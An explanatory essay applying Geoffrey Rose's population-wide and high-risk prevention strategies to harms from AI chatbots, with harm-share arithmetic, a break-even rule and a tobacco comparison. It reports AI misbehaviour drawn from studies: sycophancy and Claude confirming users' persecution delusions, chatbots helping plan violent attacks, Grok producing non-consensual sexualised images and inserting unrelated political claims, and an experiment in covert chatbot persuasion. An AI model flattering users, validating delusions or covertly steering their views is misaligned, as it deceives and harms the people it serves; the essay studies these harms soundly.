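# Population-Wide and High-Risk Strategies for Reducing Harm from Widely Used AI Models

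## The two strategies, and the harms of a widely used AI model

Public health has two broad strategies for preventing harm. A population strategy lowers everyone's risk, usually by a small amount per person, as a cigarette tax does. A high-risk strategy identifies the people most likely to suffer or cause harm and acts only on them, as when a doctor screens patients for high blood pressure and treats those who have it. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist who studied heart disease, contrasted the two in a 1981 article on the lessons of cardiovascular prevention and in the 1985 paper "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations". He also founded the Whitehall Study of English civil servants. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* recounts that the study later showed health improving with each step up in pay grade.

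Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT, and the governments that regulate them, now face a version of the same choice. They can change the model for everyone who uses it, or they can look for the few users who are dangerous or in danger and intervene with them.

### Why a person falls ill, and why a population does

Doctors ask why this patient fell ill at this time. Researchers usually answer by comparing sick people with healthy people from the same population. Rose pointed out that this method can detect only causes that vary within the population. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would show no effect of smoking, and researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In a narrow sense they would be right, because where everyone smokes, inherited susceptibility determines who gets the cancer.

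Rose's main illustration was blood pressure in two groups of middle-aged men, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same proportion within each group, probably for much the same, mainly genetic, reasons. But the whole distribution was higher among the civil servants, and hypertension was common among them and absent among the nomads. Someone could fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another without knowing why hypertension was so common in London. Rose called the reasons for differences between individuals the causes of cases, and the reasons for differences between populations the causes of incidence, meaning the rate at which new cases arise in a population.

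The causes of differences between individuals can be completely different from the causes of differences between populations. Cholesterol levels in East Finland, where heart disease was very common, barely overlapped with those in Japan, where it was rare, and Rose attributed the difference to national diet. Yet within any one country, researchers had found it almost impossible to relate people's cholesterol to their individual diets. Differences between neighbours were mostly genetic, while differences between countries were environmental, which is why migrants tend to acquire the disease rates of the place they move to.

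### Cutting off the tail, or shifting the curve

Each kind of cause has its own kind of prevention. If the distribution of risk in a population is drawn as a curve, the people in most danger are in a long tail on the right. The high-risk strategy is meant to cut off that tail, while the population strategy is meant to move the whole curve to the left.

Rose saw several advantages in the high-risk strategy. The advice suits the person who gets it, so both patient and doctor have a reason to take it seriously. In one trial Rose's team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out roughly 1,500 smokers who also had other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them. Many quit, and Rose thought this was because they had learned of a special reason to stop. The strategy also makes good use of limited money and staff by concentrating them where the need is greatest.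 If a treatment's side effects are about the same for everyone, the balance of benefit and harm is best among those with the most to gain.

The high-risk strategy depends on screening, which is expensive, has to be repeated because people's risk changes, and tends to attract those who need it least. Screening also finds many borderline cases for whom doctors have no suitable treatment, and it is weak at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, 2% of the men had both conventional risk factors and early signs of heart disease. Within five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men. Most of this highest-risk group therefore had no heart attack in that time, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men. Rose's deeper objections were that a high-risk strategy leaves the causes of the disease in place, so each new generation needs the same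 screening and treatment again, and that it asks people to behave differently from everyone around them, which few manage for long.

The population strategy does better on these points. It addresses underlying causes, and once a new norm such as not smoking takes hold, nobody has to keep persuading individuals. Its potential benefit can also be large. Using data from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

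The great weakness of the population strategy is what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure can bring a large benefit to a population but very little to each person in it. Most people who wear a seat belt never need it. If a rule cut everyone's yearly risk of some injury from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would prevent 5,000 injuries a year in a country of 50 million, but a typical citizen would never notice. Both the public and doctors therefore have little motivation. Doctors who took up anti-smoking education lost heart when only 5 or 10% of their patients quit.

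Rose's prevention paradox concerns how little each person gains from a preventive measure, and it holds for almost any measure that covers many people who were unlikely to be harmed anyway. Writers often use the term for a different claim. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, for instance, defines it as the situation in which most of the burden of a disease comes from people at low or moderate risk. That claim is about harm share, the fraction of all harm that arises in a given group, and it can be true of one harm and false of another. Rose did observe that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk, which is central to the case for population measures.

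A small benefit per person also leaves little room for side effects. In a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused only about one death per 1,000 people a year. Rose therefore held that population measures that remove an abnormal exposure, such as smoke or polluted air, can be presumed safe to some extent, but that anyone who proposes adding something new, such as a drug or vaccine, must produce adequate evidence that it is safe.

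Rose concluded that many diseases would need both strategies for a long time and that the two seldom compete. He saw the high-risk strategy as an interim measure to protect susceptible people for as long as the causes of incidence remained unknown or beyond control. The priority was to find and control those causes. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* also describes Rose's position as a dual strategy. Its examples of whole-population measures include Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats, Finland's halving of the salt in processed foods, and smoke-free public places in Scotland, Ireland and Italy.

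### One model, a billion users

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text in reply to text. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and people use the model through an app or website. Everyone using a given version gets answers from the same weights, but the answers vary with what each person writes and what the product has stored about them.

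OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had reached more than a billion active users, CTV News reported, and in September it put weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, at 1.2 billion. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, which says that someone who has two accounts, or who visits from two devices without logging in, can be counted twice.

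A developer that hosts its model can intervene at three points. It can change the model, through further training or by altering the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It can filter the messages going in and out with a classifier, an automated test that sorts them into risky and not risky. It can also act on an account by closing it, restricting it or asking the user to prove who they are. Developers who publish their model's weights for anyone to download give up most of this control, because they cannot update a copy on someone else's machine or ban the person using it.

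The harms fall into two groups, misuse and failure. Misuse is harm that a user intends and a model helps with. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor who has written on addictive technology, cites a March 2026 report that eight of the ten most popular chatbots helped when asked to plan a violent attack. Failure is harm that the user did not intend and that comes from the model's own bad behaviour, such as giving false advice or validating a delusion. A common cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Bernstein's policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), focuses on failures of companion bots, which are chatbots that simulate a human relationship, and lists suicide, psychosis and self-harm among the documented results.

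When a model fails, the "high-risk" people are the likely victims, as in Rose's medicine, but when it is misused, they are the likely perpetrators. The people a safeguard against misuse protects may never have used the product. A heart patient gains at least a little from taking a pill, but an ordinary user who is refused because of a safeguard against someone else's attack may gain only the small share of safety that everyone gets.

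It can also be hard to attribute a failure to either the model or the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations from four countries in the Global South, including India and Nigeria. An AI judge scored conversations for safety twice, once from the text alone and once with the user's accumulated health profile. One Indian user was advised to do heavy compound exercises for muscle tone. From the text alone, the judge rated this 6, a minor risk of strain. When it also knew that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, it lowered the score to 1, the minimum, because heavy lifting could cause a severe hernia or internal tearing. Depending on the country, 20.6 to 26.3% of conversations fell in the high-risk band of 3 or below. These scores are a model's ratings of possible harm, not counts of injuries, so they are little guide to how many people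 were hurt. They do show that the same advice can be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few, who may not be recognisable from the conversation.

### Sorting the safeguards

AI safeguards can be sorted between Rose's two strategies fairly simply, by whether they depend on a judgement about who the user is. Default safeguards, which protect every user without any such judgement, belong to the population strategy, while account-level measures, which act on a particular user, belong to the high-risk strategy. The table sorts the main safeguards this way, including several from the laws and bills that Bernstein surveys.

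| Safeguard | Whom it affects | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to flatter less | Every user | Population |
| Filters that block certain messages, whoever sends them | Every user | Population |
| Notices that a bot is not human, and reminders to take a break | Every user, though some rules cover only minors | Population |
| Remote repair or withdrawal of a harmful feature | Every user of the feature | Population |
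| Crisis resources when a user writes about suicide | Users whose messages suggest danger | High-risk |
| Alerts to a parent or the authorities | Users whose messages suggest danger | High-risk |
| Age limits on companion bots | All minors | High-risk, by group |
| Identity checks before access to riskier abilities | Users who ask for those abilities | High-risk, on top of a default refusal |
| Account bans | Users whom the company judges to be misusing the model | High-risk |

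Some of these measures could be classed under the other strategy. A filter tests every message, so it works like medical screening and makes the same kinds of mistakes. It belongs under the population strategy because a given message has the same consequence whoever sends it. Age limits affect millions of people, most of whom would come to no harm without them, but they fall under the high-risk strategy because Rose counted special protection for any particularly susceptible group, such as small babies, as part of that strategy.

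Rose's caution about side effects probably applies to AI models too. Training a model to flatter less looks like removing a harmful exposure, while a break reminder or a scripted crisis message adds something new that needs its own evidence of safety. The comparison is loose, though, because removal can also cause harm. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with companion bots were greatly distressed when a new version changed the bot's personality. This evidence comes from a user forum, so it shows that such distress occurs but not how common it is.

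### Public health ideas in writing about AI

Researchers have begun to study AI the way epidemiologists study air or diet. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as an exposure and borrows a distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of a chatbot. Ambient exposure reaches people whether or not they use AI, for example when an insurer's algorithm decides a claim. Pollution is tied to a place, but a single model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. Parikh and colleagues also compare AI use to drinking, which depends on both taste and taxation, so they expect both education and regulation to affect AI use.

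Rose's point about uniform exposure matters here. Suppose a model validates delusions slightly too readily in every conversation. A comparison of users who became delusional with users who did not would pick out earlier mental illness, isolation, or very long sessions, and the harm would seem to come from the users. The model's contribution would show up only in a comparison between models, or before and after an update. Parikh and colleagues recommend studies of roughly this kind, which treat a change in a platform's safety filters as a natural experiment. They also point out that the parallel with soft water or cigarettes is imperfect because a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people with the same daily use may have had quite different exposures.

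They acknowledge that the pollution analogy has limits, because AI can help as well as harm, and moderate use may be beneficial where extreme use is damaging. Prevention should therefore reduce the danger in each conversation, since cutting the total amount of conversation could also do harm. Their survey data, from 1,163 American adults, cover only use. Among respondents, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more.

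Bernstein's argument draws on drug and car regulation and first appeared in shorter form in Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). The 2026 brief describes three layers of harm from companion bots: missing guardrails, designs that foster dependence, and the displacement of human relationships, above all for children. Drugmakers must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and Bernstein wants the same rule for companion bots. Because many bots are already on the market, the power to order recalls is more urgent. Regulators seldom use that power because most recalls are voluntary, but companies know it exists. Bots are also easier to recall than drugs because developers can disable a harmful feature remotely, without any action by users, as carmakers now do with software faults.

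The brief's strongest argument for acting on everyone at once is that a company that makes its bot less addictive on its own loses users to rivals that do not, so only a rule that binds them all can raise the standard. Bernstein then reinterprets proposed bans on companion bots for minors as recalls, which keep a product from children until its maker has redesigned it. This combines the two strategies by pressing companies to change the product while protecting a susceptible group. The brief documents serious cases and cites research in which heavy, long-term use was associated with more loneliness, but its weakness is that it does not estimate how the harm divides between a vulnerable minority and everyone else.

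Neither work builds on Rose, and nobody seems yet to have applied Rose's argument to the harms of AI models. The nearest attempt concerns AI as a tool for prevention. In *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) consider chatbots that give people tailored advice about alcohol or drugs. They argue that such a system can act only on individuals, so it may tell someone that alcohol is too easy to buy nearby but cannot make it harder to buy. They also describe an "individualising pull" in prevention, which draws money and attention towards measures with visible effects on identifiable people. A developer that hosts its own model is better placed than these chatbots because it can change the conditions for every user at once.

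*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) argues that regulators can act on patterns across a population before anyone understands the mechanism, as John Snow did when he traced disease to contaminated water without knowing of the bacterium, and as early research on smoking and lung cancer allowed. It adds that such patterns must be measured in a standard way. Early cholesterol tests were too unreliable to compare populations until an American programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Rose could compare nomads with civil servants because both groups had blood pressure readings on the same scale. There is no such scale yet for the risk that a person runs, or poses, by using an AI model, and Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

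## When many small risks add up to more harm than a few large ones

The choice between the two strategies depends heavily on how the harm divides between people at high risk and everyone else. If a small group suffers or causes most of the harm, acting on that group could prevent most of it. If the harm is spread across millions of people who each carry a small risk, even a perfect programme for the high-risk group would leave most of it in place. A group at high risk may be too small to produce many cases, so the risk per person is not enough to decide between the strategies.

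### Working out a group's share

A group's harm share is its size multiplied by its risk, divided by the sum of the same product over all groups:

harm share = (group's size × group's risk) ÷ (sum of size × risk over all groups)

Rose's example was Down's syndrome, which is more common among the babies of older mothers.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Cases per 1,000 births | Share of all cases |
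|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30 to 34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35 to 39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40 to 44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

For mothers under 30, size times risk is 78 × 0.7, or 54.6. The same product for all five rows adds up to about 108, so the youngest mothers have 54.6 ÷ 108 of the cases, or about 51%. Mothers of 40 and over have 13%. (The rows imply an overall rate of about 1.1 per 1,000, while the original table prints 1.5, but the shares agree with the rows to within about a percentage point.)

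The risk of having a baby with Down syndrome was roughly 20 times as high for mothers aged 40 or over as for mothers under 30. But there were 78 times as many mothers under 30, so the younger group had about four times as many cases. In general, if a high-risk group has N times the risk of a low-risk group, the low-risk group produces more cases when it has more than N times as many people.

The answer also depends on how widely "high-risk" is defined. Mothers of 35 and over had 6% of the births and 29% of the cases. In the British heart disease project, the 2% of men at highest risk had only 12% of the heart attacks, but the 16% with early signs of disease had 41%. A wider definition captures more of the harm but also includes more people who would have been fine, and if it is wide enough, the programme is effectively a population measure. The long argument over whether moderate or heavy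 drinkers account for most alcohol problems is partly about where to draw the line between the two groups.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a population measure cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction, *a*. It then prevents a fraction *a* of all the harm, however the harm divides. Three things limit a high-risk measure: the harm share of the group it is aimed at (*S*), the fraction of that group it finds (*s*), and how much it reduces the risk of those it finds (*e*). It prevents *S* × *s* × *e* of all the harm. The population measure therefore prevents more when

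*a* > *S* × *s* × *e*

In Rose's table, *S* for mothers of 40 and over is 13%, so a measure confined to them could prevent at most 13% of cases, even if it found every one of them and always worked. If it found half of them and was 60% effective, it would prevent 0.13 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 4%. A population measure would do better if it cut everyone's risk by more than about 4%.

If a few people account for nearly all the harm, *S* is close to 1, and the same programme, which finds half of them and is 60% effective, prevents about 30% of the harm. A population measure would have to cut risk by more than 30% to prevent more, which would be hard to achieve with a tax or a warning label.

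The rule counts only harm prevented and treats all cases as equally bad. It leaves out the cost of each measure, the people a high-risk programme wrongly picks out, and the side effects a population measure has on everyone. Ranking one measure above another also doesn't imply that the weaker one should be dropped. If the two work independently, together they prevent *a* + (1 − *a*) × *S* × *s* × *e*. A population measure that prevents 10% of harm and a high-risk measure that prevents 30% would together prevent 37%, which fits Rose's view that the strategies seldom compete.

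### How a small shift shrinks a tail

Population measures usually change each person only slightly, but because of the shape of the curve, *a* need not be small.

Suppose a risk factor such as blood pressure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and danger begins two standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread, and about two-thirds are within one standard deviation of the average. About 2.28% of people are above the danger threshold. If everyone's level falls by a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold is 2.1 standard deviations above the new average, and only 1.79% of people are above it, a reduction of about a fifth.

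In a population of a million, about 4,900 people have moved back across the line, all from just beyond it. The curve falls so steeply there that about a fifth of the people past the line are within a tenth of a standard deviation of it. The proportional effect is greater for rarer dangers. With the line at three standard deviations, the same shift cuts the number of people beyond it by 28%.

A population-wide strategy works only if it lowers risk across the whole population. It achieves little when most people's risk is already close to zero, since lowering it further prevents almost nothing. It also fails when the highest-risk users do not change along with the average user. For example, a notice that makes the average reader more careful with chemicals will probably not affect someone who wants to poison a relative at all, because that person's motive is not just a stronger form of ordinary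 curiosity about chemistry.

The break-even rule can allow for this by using different risk reductions for the high-risk group and everyone else. Suppose the high-risk group accounts for 95% of the harm, and a population measure cuts everyone else's risk by 30% but leaves the high-risk group's unchanged. The measure prevents 30% of the remaining 5%, or 1.5% of the total harm. But a measure that applies to everyone can also reduce the high-risk group's risk more than other people's, as a lock on a medicine cabinet might.

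### How failures divide among conversations

The best evidence on how AI failures are distributed comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not really theirs, or hand over personal decisions in ways that did not reflect their values.

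Two AI models screened and rated the conversations, and no researcher read them. The smaller model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, which left about 110,000. The larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on each kind of distortion. It also rated conditions that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability. On 50 test conversations that a person had also rated, it gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the smaller model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe.

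Severe reality distortion, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, was the most common kind of severe distortion, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In one cluster, users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Mostly Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, and it rarely invented information outright. Users built on its agreement, and their beliefs grew more elaborate as the conversation went on.

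Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, were more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations.

These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to. The researchers also looked for signs in the text that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who still believe something false do not report it as a harm, and people who regret acting on Claude's guidance may never return to say so.

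Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Each topic's share of the harm also depends on its size. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the sizes and gives slightly higher rates for some topics. The last column below is size times rate.

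| Topic | Share of conversations | Rate of moderate or severe potential | Rated moderate or severe, per 10,000 conversations of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | about 40% | near 0% | close to 0 |
| Education and career | about 38% | under 1% | under 38 |
| Business and finance | about 26% | about 1.2% | about 31 |
| Science and technology | about 17% | under 1% | under 17 |
| Creative arts | about 14% | under 1% | under 14 |
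| Legal and government | under 8% | about 3% | under 24 |
| Healthcare and wellness | under 8% | 5 to 5.6% | under 45 |
| Society and culture | under 8% | 5 to 6.2% | under 50 |
| Relationships and lifestyle | under 8% | 8 to 9.5% | under 76 |

A conversation about relationships was about seven times as likely as one about business to get a moderate or severe rating. But there were at least three times as many conversations about business, and if relationships make up 4% of traffic, the two topics account for about the same number of these ratings. Software accounts for almost none of them, despite its many conversations, because its rate is so low.

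These shares cannot be made much more exact. The riskiest topics are known only to be under 8% each, and one conversation can belong to several topics, as when someone wants to quit a job after a row with a spouse. The total is also uncertain because the study's counts must overlap. It found 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, 7,883 with distorted value judgements and 13,172 with distorted actions, which puts the true total between 88 and 188 per 10,000. The three most personal topics may well account for most of these conversations, but these figures are not enough to prove it.

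Extra care with conversations about relationships is a default safeguard, because it covers anyone who raises the subject rather than a particular group of people. The same person may ask Claude about code in the morning and a divorce at night.

### How much could helping the most vulnerable achieve?

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose steadily with the user's vulnerability, as did the proportion of cases with signs of actual harm. These findings seem to support a high-risk strategy, but the sizes of the groups limit how strongly they do.

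About 30 in every 10,000 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, while 88 to 188 in every 10,000 had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Even if every conversation with a severely vulnerable user had this potential, they would make up at most about a third of the conversations that did, and perhaps no more than a sixth. A programme that found half of these users' conversations and was 60% effective would therefore prevent at most 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Changing the model to make distortion 10% less common in all conversations would prevent at least as many.

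This conclusion is weaker if the high-risk group includes people with moderate vulnerability, because the group then grows to about 2% of conversations, which is large enough to contain all the problem cases. The limit also disappears for the worst outcomes. Severe reality distortion occurs in only about 8 conversations per 10,000, so the severely vulnerable could account for all of it. Nobody has published the overlap between vulnerability and these failures, but it seems quite possible that mild and moderate failures are widely spread while the most serious ones fall mainly on people who were already in crisis.

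Whether the mild cases add up to more harm than the severe ones depends on how bad each case is. For every conversation with severe reality distortion, there were about five with moderate and 22 with mild distortion. A mild case is something like failing to correct a wrong statistic. The severe cases do more total harm than the mild ones if each is more than about 22 times as harmful, which is plausible when a severe case involves a persecution delusion. No one has measured how much more harmful the severe cases are.

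The study also counted conversations rather than people. A user in crisis who opens ten chats in a week counts ten times, so a small number of people could account for many of the severe cases. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users are in crisis, which are closer to what a high-risk strategy needs.

### Advice, flattery and repeated exposure

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) allows a more exact calculation for a milder failure, sycophancy. Among a million conversations from March and April 2026, it found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated test found sycophancy in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships.

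Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09). The other two-thirds were about other topics. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy than relationships, 38% compared with 25%, but fewer cases because fewer people asked about it. Anthropic targeted relationships for extra training because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, which is the same reasoning as Rose's. In a stress test on relationship questions, the newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor. If that carried over to ordinary use, it would remove about a sixth of all sycophantic guidance conversations, before counting the gains that also appeared on other topics. Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

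The study also reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user did not. People pushed back in roughly 16% of conversations, so about three-quarters of the sycophantic conversations involved no pushback. A safeguard that covered only conversations with pushback would miss most of the sycophantic ones, just as a programme for older mothers would miss most cases in Rose's table.

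The risk from health advice seems to be spread even more widely. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the median safety score was 6 in all four countries, and most answers were rated safe. Yet in every country most users had at least one health conversation in the high-risk band. This follows from repeated use. If about a quarter of conversations are high-risk, and each is independent of the last, someone who has three has a better than even chance that at least one will be high-risk. The questions most likely to get an unsafe answer concerned the user's own symptoms, test results and medicines, and older users and women asked these disproportionately often. Some users therefore face more risk than others, but nearly every regular user faces some.

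*Beyond Her* (2026), a paper on companion bots that play a character, found that users in its "Healthy Group" contributed the largest share of the exchanges that its tests marked as risky. This resembles the prevention paradox, but it is not a case of a small risk multiplied by many people, because the vulnerable groups also had a lower overall rate of such exchanges. Most of the marked content was harassment and violence, which may be part of the story in role-play. Counting risky messages is a poor way to measure harm, because the same message can leave one user unaffected and badly upset another.

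### Why users may not ask for protection

When users rate one of Claude's answers with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the conversation is sent to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues found in this feedback that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, or had come to resent its moral judgements. But it was above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

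This makes Rose's problem of weak motivation worse. Someone who wears a seat belt at least knows that crashes are bad, but a user may feel better after a chatbot confirms their suspicions, and would probably dislike a version that disagreed.

If people prefer agreement, that may also raise the risk for everyone, because developers train models partly on what people prefer, and training can push every conversation slightly towards agreement. In Rose's terms, that would be a cause of incidence. The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and had a standard preference model (a model trained to predict which answers people would choose) pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model did not seem to create the problem on those prompts, but it did not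 correct it either.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate rose within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. The increase might reflect changes in the models, in who sends feedback, or in how willing people are to confide in a chatbot, but the researchers could not separate these effects.

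### A small push on many people

Political persuasion is a good test of the case for population-wide measures because a company's instructions to its chatbot can reach every user. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A subtler attempt to persuade users might go unnoticed.

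Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure how much a chatbot could change people's views by stealth. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

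Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The chatbot covertly tried to persuade people about basic income, but it brought up the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the treated group never encountered it. The effect was also small among those who did, and adjusting for exposure only doubled the estimate, to 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest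 openings, but were no more persuaded.

The effect on average opinion is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each. If the effects add up, a company could match the covert campaign by having one openly persuasive conversation with about one user in eleven. The participants were paid to have theirs, so getting that many users to have one without payment would be harder than it sounds. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

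An effect this small could still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. The harm would then be the kind Rose described, too small to detect in any one person and visible only in the total. It would also be hard to prevent by identifying susceptible people, because no group clearly stood out. Users who trusted the chatbot moved somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest independent audits to check whether a chatbot has begun to give more politicised answers to the same prompts. Such audits focus on the chatbot rather than on particular users, so they would protect all users equally.

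The experiment probably overstates the effect of covert persuasion in some ways, because few people have firm views on basic income and participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. It probably understates the effect in other ways, because the instructions were deliberately restrained, nobody trained the model to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. Treated users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

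An average close to zero can also hide a minority who are badly affected. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, draw this lesson from research on adolescents, which linked social media use to better mood in some, worse mood in others, and little change in the rest. They argue that safety tests that judge one answer at a time will miss harm that builds up over many acceptable answers, such as repeated reassurance that gradually makes other views harder to consider. They argue by analogy and say that repeated use is not harmful in itself, but their argument points to a gap in the evidence. The Claude studies looked at single conversations and the persuasion experiment lasted eight weeks, so neither could detect harm that took a year to appear.

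### Deliberate misuse

Misuse probably follows a different pattern. Most people never ask a chatbot to help them hurt someone, so their risk is near zero, and making them a little more careful would prevent almost no harm. The Claude study doesn't test this because it excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) covers 50,041 public conversations on X in which people asked Grok to generate an image. In 1,526 of them, about 3%, Grok produced a sexualised image of someone who had apparently not consented. In 57 of these, the requester claimed to be the person in the picture, so some may have been consensual. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who requested images.

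Harm was even more concentrated within that small group. Most of the 839 were linked to only one case each, but 170 repeat requesters, under 1% of everyone who asked for an image, were responsible for 56% of the cases. The nine most active were responsible for 20%, or about 34 cases each.

A high-risk strategy is far more promising here than in Rose's table, but its effect is still limited. If X had banned every offender immediately after a first case, it would have prevented the 687 later cases, or 45% of the total, but not the 839 first cases. Even that assumes that X missed no offenders and that nobody returned under a new name, so a real programme would prevent less. A default safeguard that stopped Grok from undressing real people, whoever asked, would do better than even a perfect ban if it blocked more than 45% of such images.

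Concentrated harm does not automatically favour a high-risk strategy. A default refusal applies to everyone, but nearly all of its effect falls on the few who make the request, because ordinary users had almost no risk of causing harm to begin with. Its success depends on how well it holds up against people trying to get around it, and repeat offenders have the most practice at that.

Harm could be far more concentrated for attacks that kill many people. If one of a chatbot's 100 million users would use it to kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is the same as if every user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one death, but a measure that made the typical user slightly safer would save nobody. When *S* is this close to 1, a population measure is the better choice only if it cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than *s* × *e*. It may well do so, since *s* could be tiny when the attacker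 is one user in 100 million and has not yet done anything. Past cases offer little help in estimating these quantities, because attacks on that scale are too rare to provide the data for a table like Rose's.

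## Tobacco: taxes and rules for everyone, and help for individual smokers

Tobacco is a good test of the two strategies because governments have used both for decades and it is fairly easy to tell whether someone has stopped smoking. Smokers suffer most of the harm, so their harm share is close to 1. A measure's effect therefore depends on how many smokers it reaches and how many of those quit because of it.

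The World Health Organization (WHO) groups the main measures into a package called MPOWER, which includes taxes, smoke-free laws, advertising bans, warnings and help with quitting. According to WHO (2025), at least one of these measures protects 6.1 billion people at its best-practice standard. Only four countries have adopted the whole package, and nearly 20% of the world's adults still use tobacco or nicotine products, according to the *WHO tobacco trends report* from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

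### What a higher price does

The price elasticity of cigarettes is the percentage change in consumption for each 1% change in price. *The health, poverty, and financial consequences of a cigarette price increase*, which modelled 500 million male smokers in 13 middle-income countries, cites reviews that put it between −0.2 and −0.6, with an average of −0.4. At that average, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 4%, roughly half from people quitting and half from people smoking less.

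Some groups respond much more than others. *Impact of cigarette tax increase on health and financing outcomes*, a model of four Indian states, used these values:

| Group | Elasticity | Change in smoking after a 10% price rise |
|---|---|---|
| All smokers | −0.40 | −4% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | −0.80 | −8% |
| Poorest fifth | −0.64 | −6.4% |
| Richest fifth | −0.12 | −1.2% |

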